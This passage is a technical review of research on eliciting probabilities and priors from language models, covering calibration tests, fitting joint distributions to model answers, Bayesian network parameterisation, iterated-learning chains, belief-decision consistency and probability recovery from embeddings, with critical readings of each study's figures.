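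Selby and colleagues also compared the models with six psychology researchers interviewed in an earlier study about typical small-to-medium effects in their specialities. Most models centred their distributions on an effect size of 0.2 to 0.25, while GPT-4 centred its distribution on about 0.5. Textbooks define a small effect as 0.2 and a medium one as 0.5, so the models may have been repeating those definitions. Telling the models to answer as specialists in different fields made no noticeable difference.

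For correlations, the models' distributions had little in common with the experts'. Most were U-shaped, with the probability concentrated at both ends of the scale. The experts could be wrong about their own fields, but a typical correlation is unlikely to be almost zero or almost perfect.

### Confidence in newer models

In *OpenEstimate*, every model tended to overestimate. In all three subjects, the true average fell in the lowest quarter of the model's distribution more than a quarter of the time. For funding, it also fell in the highest quarter too often, which means the distributions were too narrow. A bell curve should have 95% of the true values within two standard deviations of its centre, but even the best models needed three to cover 80% for funding. The models were also overconfident about health, while their distributions for salaries were too wide.

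A model's more confident answers tended to be more accurate for health, but not reliably for funding or salaries. Renda and colleagues tried other system prompts, temperatures and levels of reasoning effort on o4-mini and GPT-4o, and asked for percentiles instead of parameters, but none of these changes made much difference.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The test had 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, each asking for an estimate and a 95% interval. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting.

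Larger models were more accurate. The median error was about 23% of the true value for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 90% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning had no consistent effect on accuracy. DeepSeek's reasoning model seemed to do best at its lowest setting, with a median error of 5.9%, but it ran out of tokens on most questions and answered only 11% of them.

Hobor and colleagues also wanted statistics that had never been published, but some of theirs probably had been. A quarter of the questions are about a public collection of health data that already lists figures by country, sex and year. In a small trial, answers on American health data got worse with web search, and the model's answers with search beat its unaided ones only 25% of the time. This may be because the web mostly has figures for groups other than the one in the question.

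The direction of the errors differed from that in *OpenEstimate*. For proportions in NHANES, the American health survey, the models' median answer was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. Both studies used this survey, so the tendency to overestimate seems to depend on which quantities the questions cover, and no fixed correction would work for both.

Researchers can correct the intervals if they have some known answers from the same subject. Hobor and colleagues used conformal prediction, which measures how far a model's past errors exceeded its stated intervals and widens new intervals to match. Coverage rose to nearly 95% in most cases. They describe the intervals as growing two to five times wider, but their formula places each bound at that multiple of the original full width from the answer, so the new intervals are four to ten times as wide. At a multiple of three, an answer of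 20% with an interval from 18% to 22% becomes 20% with an interval from 8% to 32%. The wider interval better reflects the model's likely error but is much less useful.

### Data from after training

A model is unlikely to recall an average that was never published, and it cannot recall data collected after its training data ended. Zou and Liu (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on such data, New York housing records from 2026, in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*. They asked the model how strongly each feature would affect the outcome and used its answers as priors for a regression on 20 records. The regression's predictions for other records were 5.8% better than those of the best conventional method. With 50 records, the gain fell to about 2%.

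When the names of the features were hidden, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated every effect as zero, and Gemini's estimates were zero or nearly so. The useful information therefore came from what the names mean. Together with the New York result, this is good evidence that models can infer relationships in data they have never seen, though the benefit is modest and unreliable. On 18 further problems, the models' estimates helped on six and did harm on four.

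Averaging 20 answers to the same question was no more accurate than using one, because the errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, even when the wording changed or the other company's model answered. Unlike extra survey records, repeated answers therefore add little new information. If one answer is as informative as five records, 20 repetitions are still only about as informative as five records.

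Much of the shared error arose because Zou and Liu asked for the effect of each feature with the others held fixed, but the models tended to give its effect on its own. The two differ when features overlap. Suppose people with diabetes weigh 10 kg more than average and people with high blood pressure 8 kg more. Because many people have both conditions, those who do might weigh only 13 kg more than average, but a model that adds the two effects would answer 18 kg. This may partly explain the overestimates in *OpenEstimate*, at least where the conditions raise the average. If so, the overestimates should be larger for questions with two or three such conditions than for questions with one.

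## Building one distribution from many answers

A model's answers about linked events often conflict, so anyone who wants a single set of probabilities has to reconcile them. Andrews and Sarkar found that the conflicts grow when the events have more logical links, and that irrelevant details in the prompt can make the conflicts ten times as large.

Answers can pass every small check, such as comparing them two at a time, without fitting any one joint distribution, as *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Suppose a model says that only 10% of adults either both smoke and drink or do neither. It gives the same figure for drinking and exercise, and for smoking and exercise. Each figure is possible alone. But every adult must do both or neither for at least one of the three pairs, because two of any three yes-or-no answers must be the same.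 The figures should therefore total at least 100%, but they total 30%.

### Fitting a distribution to small questions

In *Let's Think Var-by-Var*, Xia, Lu and Eisner (2024) asked many small questions on purpose and fitted one distribution to all the answers. A model may have no figure for laptop ownership in Nigeria, for example, but still have useful information about occupations and incomes there. One of their test questions concerns Airbnb listings in Austin that cost $201 to $500 and take four or more people. It asks how many are entire homes, private rooms, or shared or hotel rooms. The procedure has four steps:

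1. GPT-4o mini names up to four variables with at most five values each. Here they are room type, maximum occupancy, price range and property type.
2. It picks the pairs that are most closely related, and decides which direction is easier to estimate, such as occupancy given price or price given occupancy.
3. In separate calls, it estimates the overall distribution of each variable, the conditional distributions for each pair, and the answer to the original question. For listings at $401 to $500, it estimated that 70% take four or more people.
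4. A program fits a joint distribution to these figures and calculates the answer from it.

The fitted distribution is *log-linear*: the logarithm of each combination's probability is a sum of adjustable numbers, one for each value and one for each pair of values that the model linked. Four variables with five values each have only 625 combinations, so the program can calculate every probability exactly. Xia and colleagues don't ask the model for the adjustable numbers, because the best setting for each depends on what else is in the distribution. By contrast, the share of expensive listings that take four people is a fact about Austin that a model might have learned.

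The program minimises

Σ w(bᵢ − pᵢ)² − H(p),

where bᵢ is the model's figure, pᵢ is the fitted figure for the same quantity, and w sets how much the mismatches count. Subtracting the entropy, H, favours more even distributions and mainly settles what the answers leave open. If the model has related exercise to age and diet to age, but not exercise to diet, the fit treats exercise and diet as unrelated within each age group.

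### When the answers contradict one another

If no distribution matches all the answers, the fit spreads the mismatch over them. In the invented exercise example, the direct answer for all adults was 65%, while the subgroup answers implied 53.5%. With an entropy term too small to matter, the result is:

| Quantity | Model's answer | Fitted figure |
|---|---|---|
| Adults under 40 | 35% | 35.6% |
| Under-40s who exercise weekly | 60% | 62.6% |
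| Older adults who exercise weekly | 50% | 54.8% |
| All adults who exercise weekly | 65% | 57.6% |

The fitted probabilities satisfy the law of total probability, but they could all still be far from the truth, because the procedure doesn't identify which answer was wrong.

Each answer has the same weight, so the number of questions also affects the outcome. If the direct answer is 65% and the model gives 50% for every subgroup, the fitted total is 55% with two equal subgroups and 52.5% with five, because more of the answers are then 50%. The lower total is an improvement if the subgroup answers are more accurate than the direct one, but not if the model had learned the national figure from a reliable source. Xia and colleagues suggest giving more weight to answers in which the model is more confident, though models' stated confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy.

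### No gain over the direct question

Xia and colleagues compared the fitted answers with data on Airbnb listings in six places, the American Time Use Survey in three years, and the World Values Survey in six countries. The questions had up to two conditions besides the place or year. For comparison, they also asked GPT-4o mini each question directly, using a similar number of calls, and averaged the replies. The table gives the total variation distance from the data, and lower is better. In the last column, the model could use only variables that appear in the dataset.

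| Questions | Direct answer | Fitted answer | Fitted, dataset variables only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time use, various outcomes | 0.094 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| Time use, activity only | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.182 |
| Airbnb, various outcomes | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.190 |
| Airbnb, price only | 0.175 | 0.180 | 0.164 |
| World Values Survey | 0.166 | 0.163 | not tested |

The fitted answers were no better overall. Xia and colleagues think the questions were too easy, because the method can help only when a model can't answer a question directly but can answer others that together imply the answer.

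The design also made a large difference unlikely, because the fit included the direct answer. This answer had so much influence that Xia and colleagues left it out when they tested the other parts of the procedure, though the model often proposed the original question again as one of its pairs. In those tests, replacing up to two of the extra variables with random ones made no significant difference, and neither did reversing up to three of the conditional questions. The model's choice of related facts therefore seems to have contributed little.

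Replacing the model's figures with the true ones reduced the error to zero, so the fitting works. But mistakes in the test questions may have hidden small differences. In one published example, the condition is that a Swede belongs to a charity, but the question is about people who don't.

### Filling in Bayesian networks

The conflicts disappear if nobody asks for the same quantity in two ways. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram with arrows between variables, such as an arrow from smoking to lung cancer. Each variable has a table that gives its distribution for every combination of its *parents*, the variables with arrows pointing to it. The probability of any full set of values is the product of one entry from each table:

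P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ).

As long as each row of a table adds up to one, the result is a coherent joint distribution. This holds even if the numbers are random, so coherence obtained this way is not evidence of accuracy.

In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025), Nafar, Venable and colleagues had models fill in the probability tables of 80 published Bayesian networks from fields such as medicine, engineering and business. They gave the models the arrows and a description of each variable. In the main method, they asked for the probability of each state separately and rescaled the answers to add up to 100%, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 became 50%, 25% and 25%. Asking for a whole row at once took fewer calls but gave worse results for seven of the eight models.

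They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits:

D = Σ p log₂(p/q),

where p is the published probability and q is the model's. If the published rate is 20% and the model says 10%, D is about 0.06. If the model says 0%, D would be infinite, so Nafar and colleagues add a tiny amount to every probability, which makes it about 4.6. A wrong zero therefore costs about 70 times as much as an answer of 10%. The divergence for a whole network is the sum over its tables, with each row weighted by how often that combination of parents occurs.

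The strongest baseline gave every state equal probability. Random numbers did worse, and so did models given no descriptions and models given questions with the variable names swapped. When asked separate questions, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all did significantly better than equal probabilities. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts, and asking GPT-4o and similar models to explain their answers made no difference overall.

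Answer-token probabilities ranked last, below random numbers, but the prompt for this method asked for the most probable state. Wagner and Abend's argument applies here too, and this error measure heavily penalizes putting nearly all the probability on one state. For GPT-4o, 12% of the states weren't among the 20 tokens whose probabilities were available, and Nafar and colleagues assigned those states a probability of zero.

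The published tables are not always good reference data either. Some tables in the collection come from expert judgement or are artificial, and Nafar and colleagues' filters did not exclude them. The networks are also public, so the models may have seen some of the tables in training.

### Adding a few observations

Nafar and colleagues then combined the model's answers with cases drawn at random from each network. If the model gives a state the probability qᵢ, and cᵢ of the n cases in that row are in that state, the combined estimate is

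(αqᵢ + cᵢ) / (α + n),

so α is the number of observations that the model's answer counts as. This is the same kind of updating as in the tests of one-question priors.

In the first version of the paper, Nafar and colleagues reported that counts alone needed at least 30 cases to match the model's answers. In the later version, GPT-4o's answers combined with only three cases did better than 30 cases alone. Much of this advantage comes from how the measure treats zeros. When the true rate is 20%, three cases have a 51% chance of containing no example. The counts then give a probability of zero, so any prior that rules out zeros would help.

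Equal probabilities are therefore the fairer comparison, and GPT-4o's answers also did better than equal probabilities at every sample size. But the gain came mostly from rows with little or no data. Nafar and colleagues set α to one divided by the total number of cases, so with three cases each answer counts as a third of an observation. The answer has little influence on a row that contains all three cases, but it completely determines a row that contains none. If a variable has three yes-or-no parents, its table has eight rows, and three cases leave at least five of them empty.

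Giving the answers five times as much weight made the results worse, even though with three cases this counts each answer as only 1.7 observations. On this measure, GPT-4o's figure for a row seems to have been worth less than two observations of that row, though observations are especially informative in networks with many probabilities close to 0% or 100%.

Lower divergence doesn't guarantee better decisions, so Nafar and colleagues also used networks to classify cases in nine real datasets. These are the average scores, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.50. The simple network assumes the other variables are unrelated once the category is known.

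| Training cases | Learned network, counts | Learned network, counts and GPT-4o | Simple network, counts | Simple network, counts and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| All | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

GPT-4o's answers alone scored 0.57 with the learned network and 0.61 with the simple one, so some data helped a lot. The results for 10 and 20 cases are too favourable, because Nafar and colleagues used all the training data to learn the arrows and the rest of it to choose α. The gains for the simple network depend heavily on the Titanic passenger list. With all the data, counts alone scored 0.11 on that list, far below random guessing, which suggests a fault in the test. Without the list, the gain at 20 cases falls from 0.05 to about 0.01, and with all the data GPT-4o's answers make the results slightly worse.

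### Chained questions

Researchers can also build a distribution without asking the model for a probability. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) adapted a method that psychologists use on people. They told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked what age he might reach. If it answered 65, they drew a new age at random between 1 and 65, say 51, and asked about a man of that age. They ran 100 such chains for 12 rounds each and treated the final answers as the model's prior for lifespans, meaning its distribution before it is given a current age.

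The argument for this assumes that each answer is a random draw from

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) p(h),

where h is the lifespan, d is the current age and p(h) is the prior. Suppose the lifespans in many chains already follow the prior. Drawing an age for each gives pairs that follow the joint distribution p(h)p(d | h). Replacing each lifespan with a new draw from p(h | d) leaves that joint distribution unchanged, so the new lifespans follow the prior too. Chains that start elsewhere approach it, provided that they can get from any lifespan to any other. Statisticians call this procedure *Gibbs sampling*.

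For a simple case, suppose men live to either 40 or 80, and the model's prior gives 40 a probability of 20%. A current age above 40 means that the man will reach 80. An age of 40 or below is twice as likely for a man who dies at 40, so the probability of that lifespan rises to one third. The share of chains at 40 then changes as follows:

| Starting lifespan | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
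|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in every chain | 100% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 20.4% |
| 80 in every chain | 0% | 16.7% | 19.4% | 19.9% |

Zhu and Griffiths estimated that GPT-4's answers for lifespans settled after two rounds, cake baking times after three, film lengths after five, pharaohs' reigns after eight, poem lengths after 10 and film takings after 11. The most common values matched those from earlier experiments with people. GPT-4 was more accurate than people on pharaohs' reigns, which people tend to overestimate. Zhu and Griffiths made these comparisons by eye, using published graphs. They mainly tested whether the model resembles people, and did not check the lifespans against mortality records.

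They also tested whether a recovered prior could predict GPT-4's other answers about how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off, but it added little compared with assuming that all strengths were equally likely. For switching on, the typical error was 0.19 with the recovered prior and 0.21 with that assumption. For switching off, the errors were 0.27 and 0.26.

### When the model gives its best guess

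The method fails if the model gives its best guess each time instead of a random draw. In the example with two lifespans, 80 is the more likely answer at every age, so every chain goes to 80 and the resulting distribution leaves out the 20% of men who die at 40. Wagner and Abend's argument is a reason to expect best guesses, since the prompt asks for a prediction. In the 2025 version of their paper, Zhu and Griffiths note that GPT-4's priors often vary less than people's, which would fit a model that gives best guesses.

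*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) describes a more misleading failure in questions about coins. In each round, the prompt gives the number of heads in 10 tosses, and the model predicts the number in another 100. That prediction sets the coin's bias for the next round's 10 tosses. GPT-4's predictions moved towards 0 and 100, which Zhu and Griffiths took as evidence of a prior that favours extreme proportions, similar to one found in people.

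A model that repeats the observed share would produce the same result. If seven of 10 tosses are heads, it predicts 70 of 100. Eventually all 10 tosses come up the same, and after that the prediction never changes. If the chains start at 30% heads, 30% of them end at all heads and 70% at all tails. Zhu and Griffiths started theirs at 30%, 50% and 70%, so such a model would produce equal peaks at 0% and 100% heads.

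Their estimate of when the chains settled does not guard against this. By that estimate, the coin chains settled after one round, but the answers kept moving towards the extremes. The statistical test they used mainly detects a shift up or down and can miss a distribution that spreads in both directions.

Cui and Yu propose starting the chains from different values, because a true prior should not depend on the starting value. GPT-4o mini's results did depend on it and closely matched the copying formula. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's chains settled around 50% heads wherever they started, while GPT-4o's always ended at all heads. Cui and Yu did not test the version of GPT-4 that Zhu and Griffiths used, so we can't be certain that version was copying.

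For lifespans, all six models gave similar distributions from every starting point, and Cui and Yu conclude that the models were sampling. But a model that always gives its best guess can also pass this test, as the example with two lifespans shows, so the test can reveal a false prior but can't confirm a real one.

The chain also fails if the model's answers reflect different assumptions from the researcher's about how the evidence arises. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 when superhuman AI would arrive, given the year of human-level AI. They drew that year at random between 2024 and the previous answer, and the final answers had a median of 2042. A model that added nine years to each given year would produce answers that average 2042, even if it stored no information about when either kind of AI would arrive.

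### Conditional answers that fit no joint distribution

Chains can settle even when the model's answers are incoherent. Suppose a model says that 60% of under-40s and 50% of older adults exercise weekly, but also that 70% of exercisers and 30% of non-exercisers are under 40. No joint distribution fits all four figures. A program that alternately redraws a person's age group from their exercise habit and their habit from their age group still settles at 55% exercising and 52% under 40. But the share of under-40s who exercise is 60% if the program stops after redrawing the habit, and 74% if it stops after redrawing the age group. If it chooses at random which to redraw at each step, the share is 67%.

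*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) uses this procedure with any number of variables and describes the result as a compromise between all the conditional answers. Xia and colleagues instead fit a distribution by minimising a chosen measure of mismatch, so the two methods can produce different coherent distributions from the same contradictory answers.

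Some evidence suggests that this kind of compromise improves accuracy. Choi and colleagues report higher accuracy on sets of related questions with known answers than when the model answers the whole set in a single pass. However, much of the improvement over asking the questions separately doesn't require the chain. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B was right 58.8% of the time when it answered questions separately, and 71.4% when it answered 64 in a single pass and could see its earlier answers.

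The chain can't remove an error that all the conditional answers share. When Choi and colleagues used the chain to draw random numbers from a known distribution, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B came much closer to the target than it did with independent draws. The instruction-tuned version's draws were biased, and the bias carried over into the chain.

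## Knowledge that decisions and internal states reveal

A model may have information that its stated probabilities leave out. The macro fallacy is one sign of this, because a model's answers about subgroups can contain information that its direct answer doesn't use. Researchers have also looked for such information in models' decisions and in the numbers they compute internally.

*Inside-Out* (2025) says a model has *hidden knowledge* when some function of its internal numbers ranks answers more accurately than any function of its outputs. In all three models tested, internal scoring found more knowledge than any external measure, with an average relative gap of 40%. But the test covered facts rather than population rates.

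### A probability in one call, a diagnosis in another

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (*Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, 2026) compared the probabilities models state with the decisions they make. They described a patient in a sentence or two, with details such as age group, sex and an abnormal heart tracing. In one call, they asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate call, they asked whether the model could decide if the patient had it, and what it would decide if it had to. If the model said it couldn't decide, they counted that as deferring.

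The four tasks concerned structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, fever in children, and colic in crying infants. The first two used real health data, and the other two used Bayesian networks built by a paediatric expert. Each task had 200 patients, and the researchers asked about each patient five times. They tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

Suppose an agent believes that a patient is ill with probability p. Let u(a, 1) be the value of action a if the patient is ill, and u(a, 0) its value if not. The agent picks the action with the highest

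p × u(a, 1) + (1 − p) × u(a, 0) + εₐ,

where εₐ is random variation that has nothing to do with the patient. The evidence about the patient affects this sum only through p. Among patients with the same p, the choice therefore depends only on the random part, which is unrelated to who is really ill. If θ is the true outcome,

P(θ | p, a) = P(θ | p).

So once the belief is known, the decision gives no further information about the outcome. This holds whatever the agent's values are, and also for some kinds of risk aversion. The belief does not have to be accurate either. An agent that overstates every risk by 20 points still satisfies the equation if it acts on the overstated figure.

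For example, suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 40% probability of being ill, then answers "yes" for half of them and "no" for the other half. If the stated 40% is the belief behind its decisions, about the same share of both halves should be ill. If 55% of the "yes" patients and 25% of the "no" patients are ill, the decisions contain information that the stated probability leaves out.

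### Sixteen failures of uncertain size

Yamin and colleagues estimated the conditional mutual information between decision and outcome, which is zero if the equation holds. All 16 pairs of model and task failed this test, because the 95% interval was above zero in each.

To measure how large the failures were, they trained a program called CatBoost to predict each decision, first from the stated probability alone and then with the true outcome added. If the outcome helps to predict the decision, the decision also helps to predict the outcome, so the test works in either direction. The table shows how much adding the outcome reduced the prediction error, measured by log loss.

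| Model | Heart disease | Infant crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 16.4% | 14.8% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.2% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.5% | 0.9% | 22.8% | −2.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.0% | 0.6% | 8.4% | 12.3% |

These figures come from the February 2026 version of the paper. A later version used random forests instead, and kept all five repeats of a patient together when splitting the data into training and test sets. The average reduction in error was 4.9% for GPT-5 at high reasoning (previously 5.2%) and 15.2% for Llama (previously 6.1%). Only eight of the 16 intervals were above zero.

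The mutual-information estimates look too high. The largest, 0.42, was for Llama on infant crying, where CatBoost gained only 0.6%. Mutual information equals the reduction in log loss that a perfect predictor would achieve, and with three possible actions, 0.42 would mean a reduction of at least 27%. The intervals may also be too narrow. Yamin and colleagues describe grouping a patient's repeats for the random forest but not for this test. If they treated the repeats as independent, the intervals should be up to √5 times as wide. At √5 times the width, four of the 16 would include zero.

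They also repeated the CatBoost comparison with the patient's evidence included. The outcome still helped significantly in 12 of the 16 pairs, by up to 15.8%, and they conclude that context doesn't fully explain the mismatch between beliefs and decisions. But the model receives only the evidence, so among patients with identical descriptions, its decisions can't be related to who is ill. A program that used the evidence perfectly would therefore gain nothing from the outcome. CatBoost was trained on only 200 patients and probably didn't learn exactly how each model uses the evidence. The same weakness could inflate the gains in the table, because the outcome also roughly indicates the stated probability.

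Noise in the stated probabilities is another possible explanation. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question, the answers had an average standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Suppose a model's underlying belief is 55% for some patients and 25% for others, but because of noise it states 40% for a few patients in each group. Decisions based on the underlying beliefs would then indicate which of these patients are more likely to be ill, even though the model doesn't systematically leave information out of its stated probabilities. Averaging the five stated probabilities for each patient before running the test would reduce this problem.

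The decisions were also close to statements of probability. The prompt defined "yes" as meaning that the patient was likely to have the condition, and it mentioned no treatment, cost or consequence. The test therefore partly resembles asking the same question in two formats. It comes closer to meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's use standard than a list of probabilities does, but it doesn't show what the model would do when a wrong diagnosis has consequences.

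### Rising risk, and what a pass would prove

An agent that acts on its stated belief should also choose "yes" over "no" at least as often when the stated risk is higher. Of the 16 pairs, only Llama on diabetes significantly violated this. Violations were more common when deferring was an option, and GPT-5 at high reasoning had none.

The later version of the paper tests all three actions together. Let dₐ = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0), which is how much better an action is when the patient is ill. As the stated risk p rises, the average

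Σ P(a | p) × dₐ

must never fall. The true values of dₐ are unknown, so a program searches for any set of values that would satisfy the condition. By this test, choices rose strictly with stated risk in nine of the 16 pairs.

Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both the independence test and this one, some agent with exactly the stated beliefs could have produced the same data. That doesn't prove that the model works this way. For example, a model that gives random probabilities and makes random decisions passes the independence test. Passing also doesn't show that the stated beliefs are accurate. Failing is more informative, because it rules out the stated probability as the belief behind a rational agent's choices.

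Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities stayed the same when the prompt included the rule for scoring them. Under absolute error, a forecaster who believes that the risk is 30% does best to answer 0%, which has an expected loss of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for the honest answer of 30%. The answers of GPT-5 at high reasoning typically moved by only 6 points, less than their usual variation between repeats, so it didn't seem to adapt them to the scoring rule. However, the prompt also asked for its best estimate. Llama's answers moved by 22 points under absolute error and by as much under squared error, where honest answers have the lowest expected loss.

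Their last test used a form of the law of total probability. They asked the model for a patient's risk directly, then recalculated it using only the model's own answers about an attribute the description had left out. They divided the gap between the two figures by the direct answer. The median relative gap was usually much larger for the language models than for random forests trained on the true probabilities.

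No model was consistently best on this test, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here. An agent can act faithfully on each figure it states even if the figures conflict. The comparison with random forests is also a little unfair, because a trained forest gives the same answer every time, while a language model's answers vary. This variation alone produces gaps unless the researchers average it out or correct for it, as Potash did.

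### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for this noise. Instead of treating a stated probability as the belief itself, they infer a single hidden number, z, from a model's answers to many prompts. For each yes-or-no decision, they assume that

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z,

where α and β depend on the prompt and β is positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. If the model has no stable belief, no single number will predict its answers well.

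They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case had 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a decision. Twelve of the decision prompts set a cut-off, expressed in different ways. For example, a prompt might tell the model to act if the probability is above 33.3%, say that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet that wins two points or loses one. If p is the probability of winning, taking the bet gains points on average when 2p > 1 − p, which is also a cut-off of one third.

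For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of a model's answers ranked cases correctly on its other answers about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A single stated probability provided more than 90% of this advantage over chance for the best models, but much less for weak ones. After accounting for z, the decisions of capable models usually contained little further information about the outcome. This is consistent with noise explaining some of the failures in the diagnostic test, though most of the models are different.

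Good prediction doesn't require the model to use its stated probabilities correctly. Weaker models often needed a higher inferred probability to say "yes" when the same choice was described as a bet. Their answers seemed to reflect a shared ranking of which cases were more likely, but not a shared probability scale. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed cut-offs.

The beliefs weren't entirely stored in the models' weights either. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five different passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the passages. A stated probability can therefore accurately reflect a conclusion the model has just reached but might not reach again.

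### Probabilities recovered from embeddings

In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for more coherent probabilities inside the model. They used 1,728 questions about dice, each paired with its complement, such as the probability of rolling a 5 and the probability of rolling any other number. They took each question's *embedding* from Gemma 2 9B, here the list of numbers that the final layer computes for the question's last token.

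They then trained two small networks. An encoder compresses the embedding into ten numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the embedding from them. In alternate stages of training, they flip the sign of the first number, z, and train the decoder to produce the embedding of the complementary question instead. So z has to capture what changes between an event and its opposite, while the other nine numbers describe what the two questions share. They read z as log-odds:

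P = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ).

Flipping the sign of z turns P into 1 − P, as the complement rule requires. The training uses neither the true probabilities nor those in the model's answers.

These are the results for 480 new questions and their complements. Incoherence is the average distance of P(A) + P(not A) from 1.

| Method | Incoherence | Correlation with truth | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
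| Stated probabilities | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated, rescaled so each pair adds up to 1 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Recovered, without the sign-flip training | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Linear probe trained on true probabilities | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones but no more accurate. Dividing each pair of stated probabilities by its sum did just as well. In Llama 3.1 8B, recovery reduced incoherence from 0.24 to 0.07 on the training questions, but the squared error rose from 0.097 to 0.113.

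Zhu and colleagues nevertheless suggest that models have a hidden ability to make more accurate judgments. Their best evidence is that incoherence fell to nearly zero and the squared error to 0.07 when they changed the prompt to put both events in one question and let Gemma reason first. This shows that Gemma could do better than its original stated answers, but the researchers didn't need access to its internals to find that out.

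The added networks supply much of the coherence. Without the sign-flip training, the recovered figures were less coherent than the stated ones, so the gain came from the researchers' pairing of each event with its complement. They also rescaled the log-odds by a factor of 5 that they chose themselves. The training doesn't determine which direction of z means "likely". In the earlier layers they tested, the recovered figures correlated negatively with the truth, by as much as −0.79, so probable events tended to get low numbers. Choosing the right direction requires known probabilities or the model's own answers.

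The correlation with the truth is harder to attribute to the method, since the training used no probabilities. The embeddings must contain something that tracks how likely the events are. But this may be little more than the answer the model was about to give, because the final layer's numbers at the last token determine the next token. On new questions, the recovered probabilities had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated ones, compared with 0.73 with the truth.

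On the training questions, figures recovered from one layer a little before the end had a correlation of 0.89 with the truth, compared with 0.80 for the stated probabilities. This seems to be better evidence, but it is the only late layer where the recovered figures matched the truth better than they matched the stated answers, so the table may have swapped those two correlations.

The linear probe's failure isn't evidence that the information is missing. The probe had a weight for each of the 3,584 numbers in Gemma 2 9B's embeddings, but only 3,456 training questions, counting complements. With more weights than questions, a probe can fit the training answers almost perfectly without finding a pattern that carries over to new dice. More generally, a probe trained on correct answers may learn the task itself instead of reading out what the model already represents.

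Zhu and colleagues did not test whether changing the model's internal numbers changes its judgments, which they leave to future work. Their results therefore can't show that the model uses the recovered quantity, even if it is present.

### Training for finer probabilities

It is also possible to train the model itself. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to estimate how likely a statement is, given a short text. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into as many as 100 equal bins and gave each bin its own token. The final estimate is

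Σ (value of the bin) × (probability of its token).

If bins at 5%, 15% and 25% have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the estimate is 16%. The answer can fall between bins, unlike a choice from a list of ranges. Wang and colleagues also spread each training label over neighbouring bins as a narrow bell curve, to preserve small differences between labels.

They used three kinds of training data. The first was statements whose likelihood people had judged, and the second was statements whose likelihood four larger language models had estimated. Where those models disagreed widely, another model rated their reasoning, and the ratings determined how much each estimate counted. The third was pairs of statements, without probabilities, in which one statement should be more likely than the other.

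The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. The first column uses the token probabilities of "true" and "false" before this training, and each later column adds a kind of training data. The figures are rank correlations with the reference labels, except for HellaSwag, where they are the share of correct choices.

| Test | Before training | Human labels | Plus model labels | Plus rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
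| UNLI, human judgments of likelihood | 0.681 | 0.813 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Circa, indirect answers to questions | 0.553 | 0.536 | 0.564 | 0.747 |
| GNLI, texts from varied fields | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.838 | 0.820 |
| EntailmentBank, rewritten hypotheses | 0.558 | 0.735 | 0.789 | 0.787 |
| e-CARE, causes and effects | 0.856 | 0.888 | 0.884 | 0.905 |
| HellaSwag, likeliest continuation | 74.9% | 75.3% | 75.5% | 95.7% |

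The model clearly had some of this ability before training. On GNLI, the readings taken before training were slightly better than any taken afterwards, and on HellaSwag they were as good as the later ones until Wang and colleagues added the rankings. Those rankings included HellaSwag examples, so the jump to 95.7% may have come from the model learning how that dataset's correct endings differ from its wrong ones.

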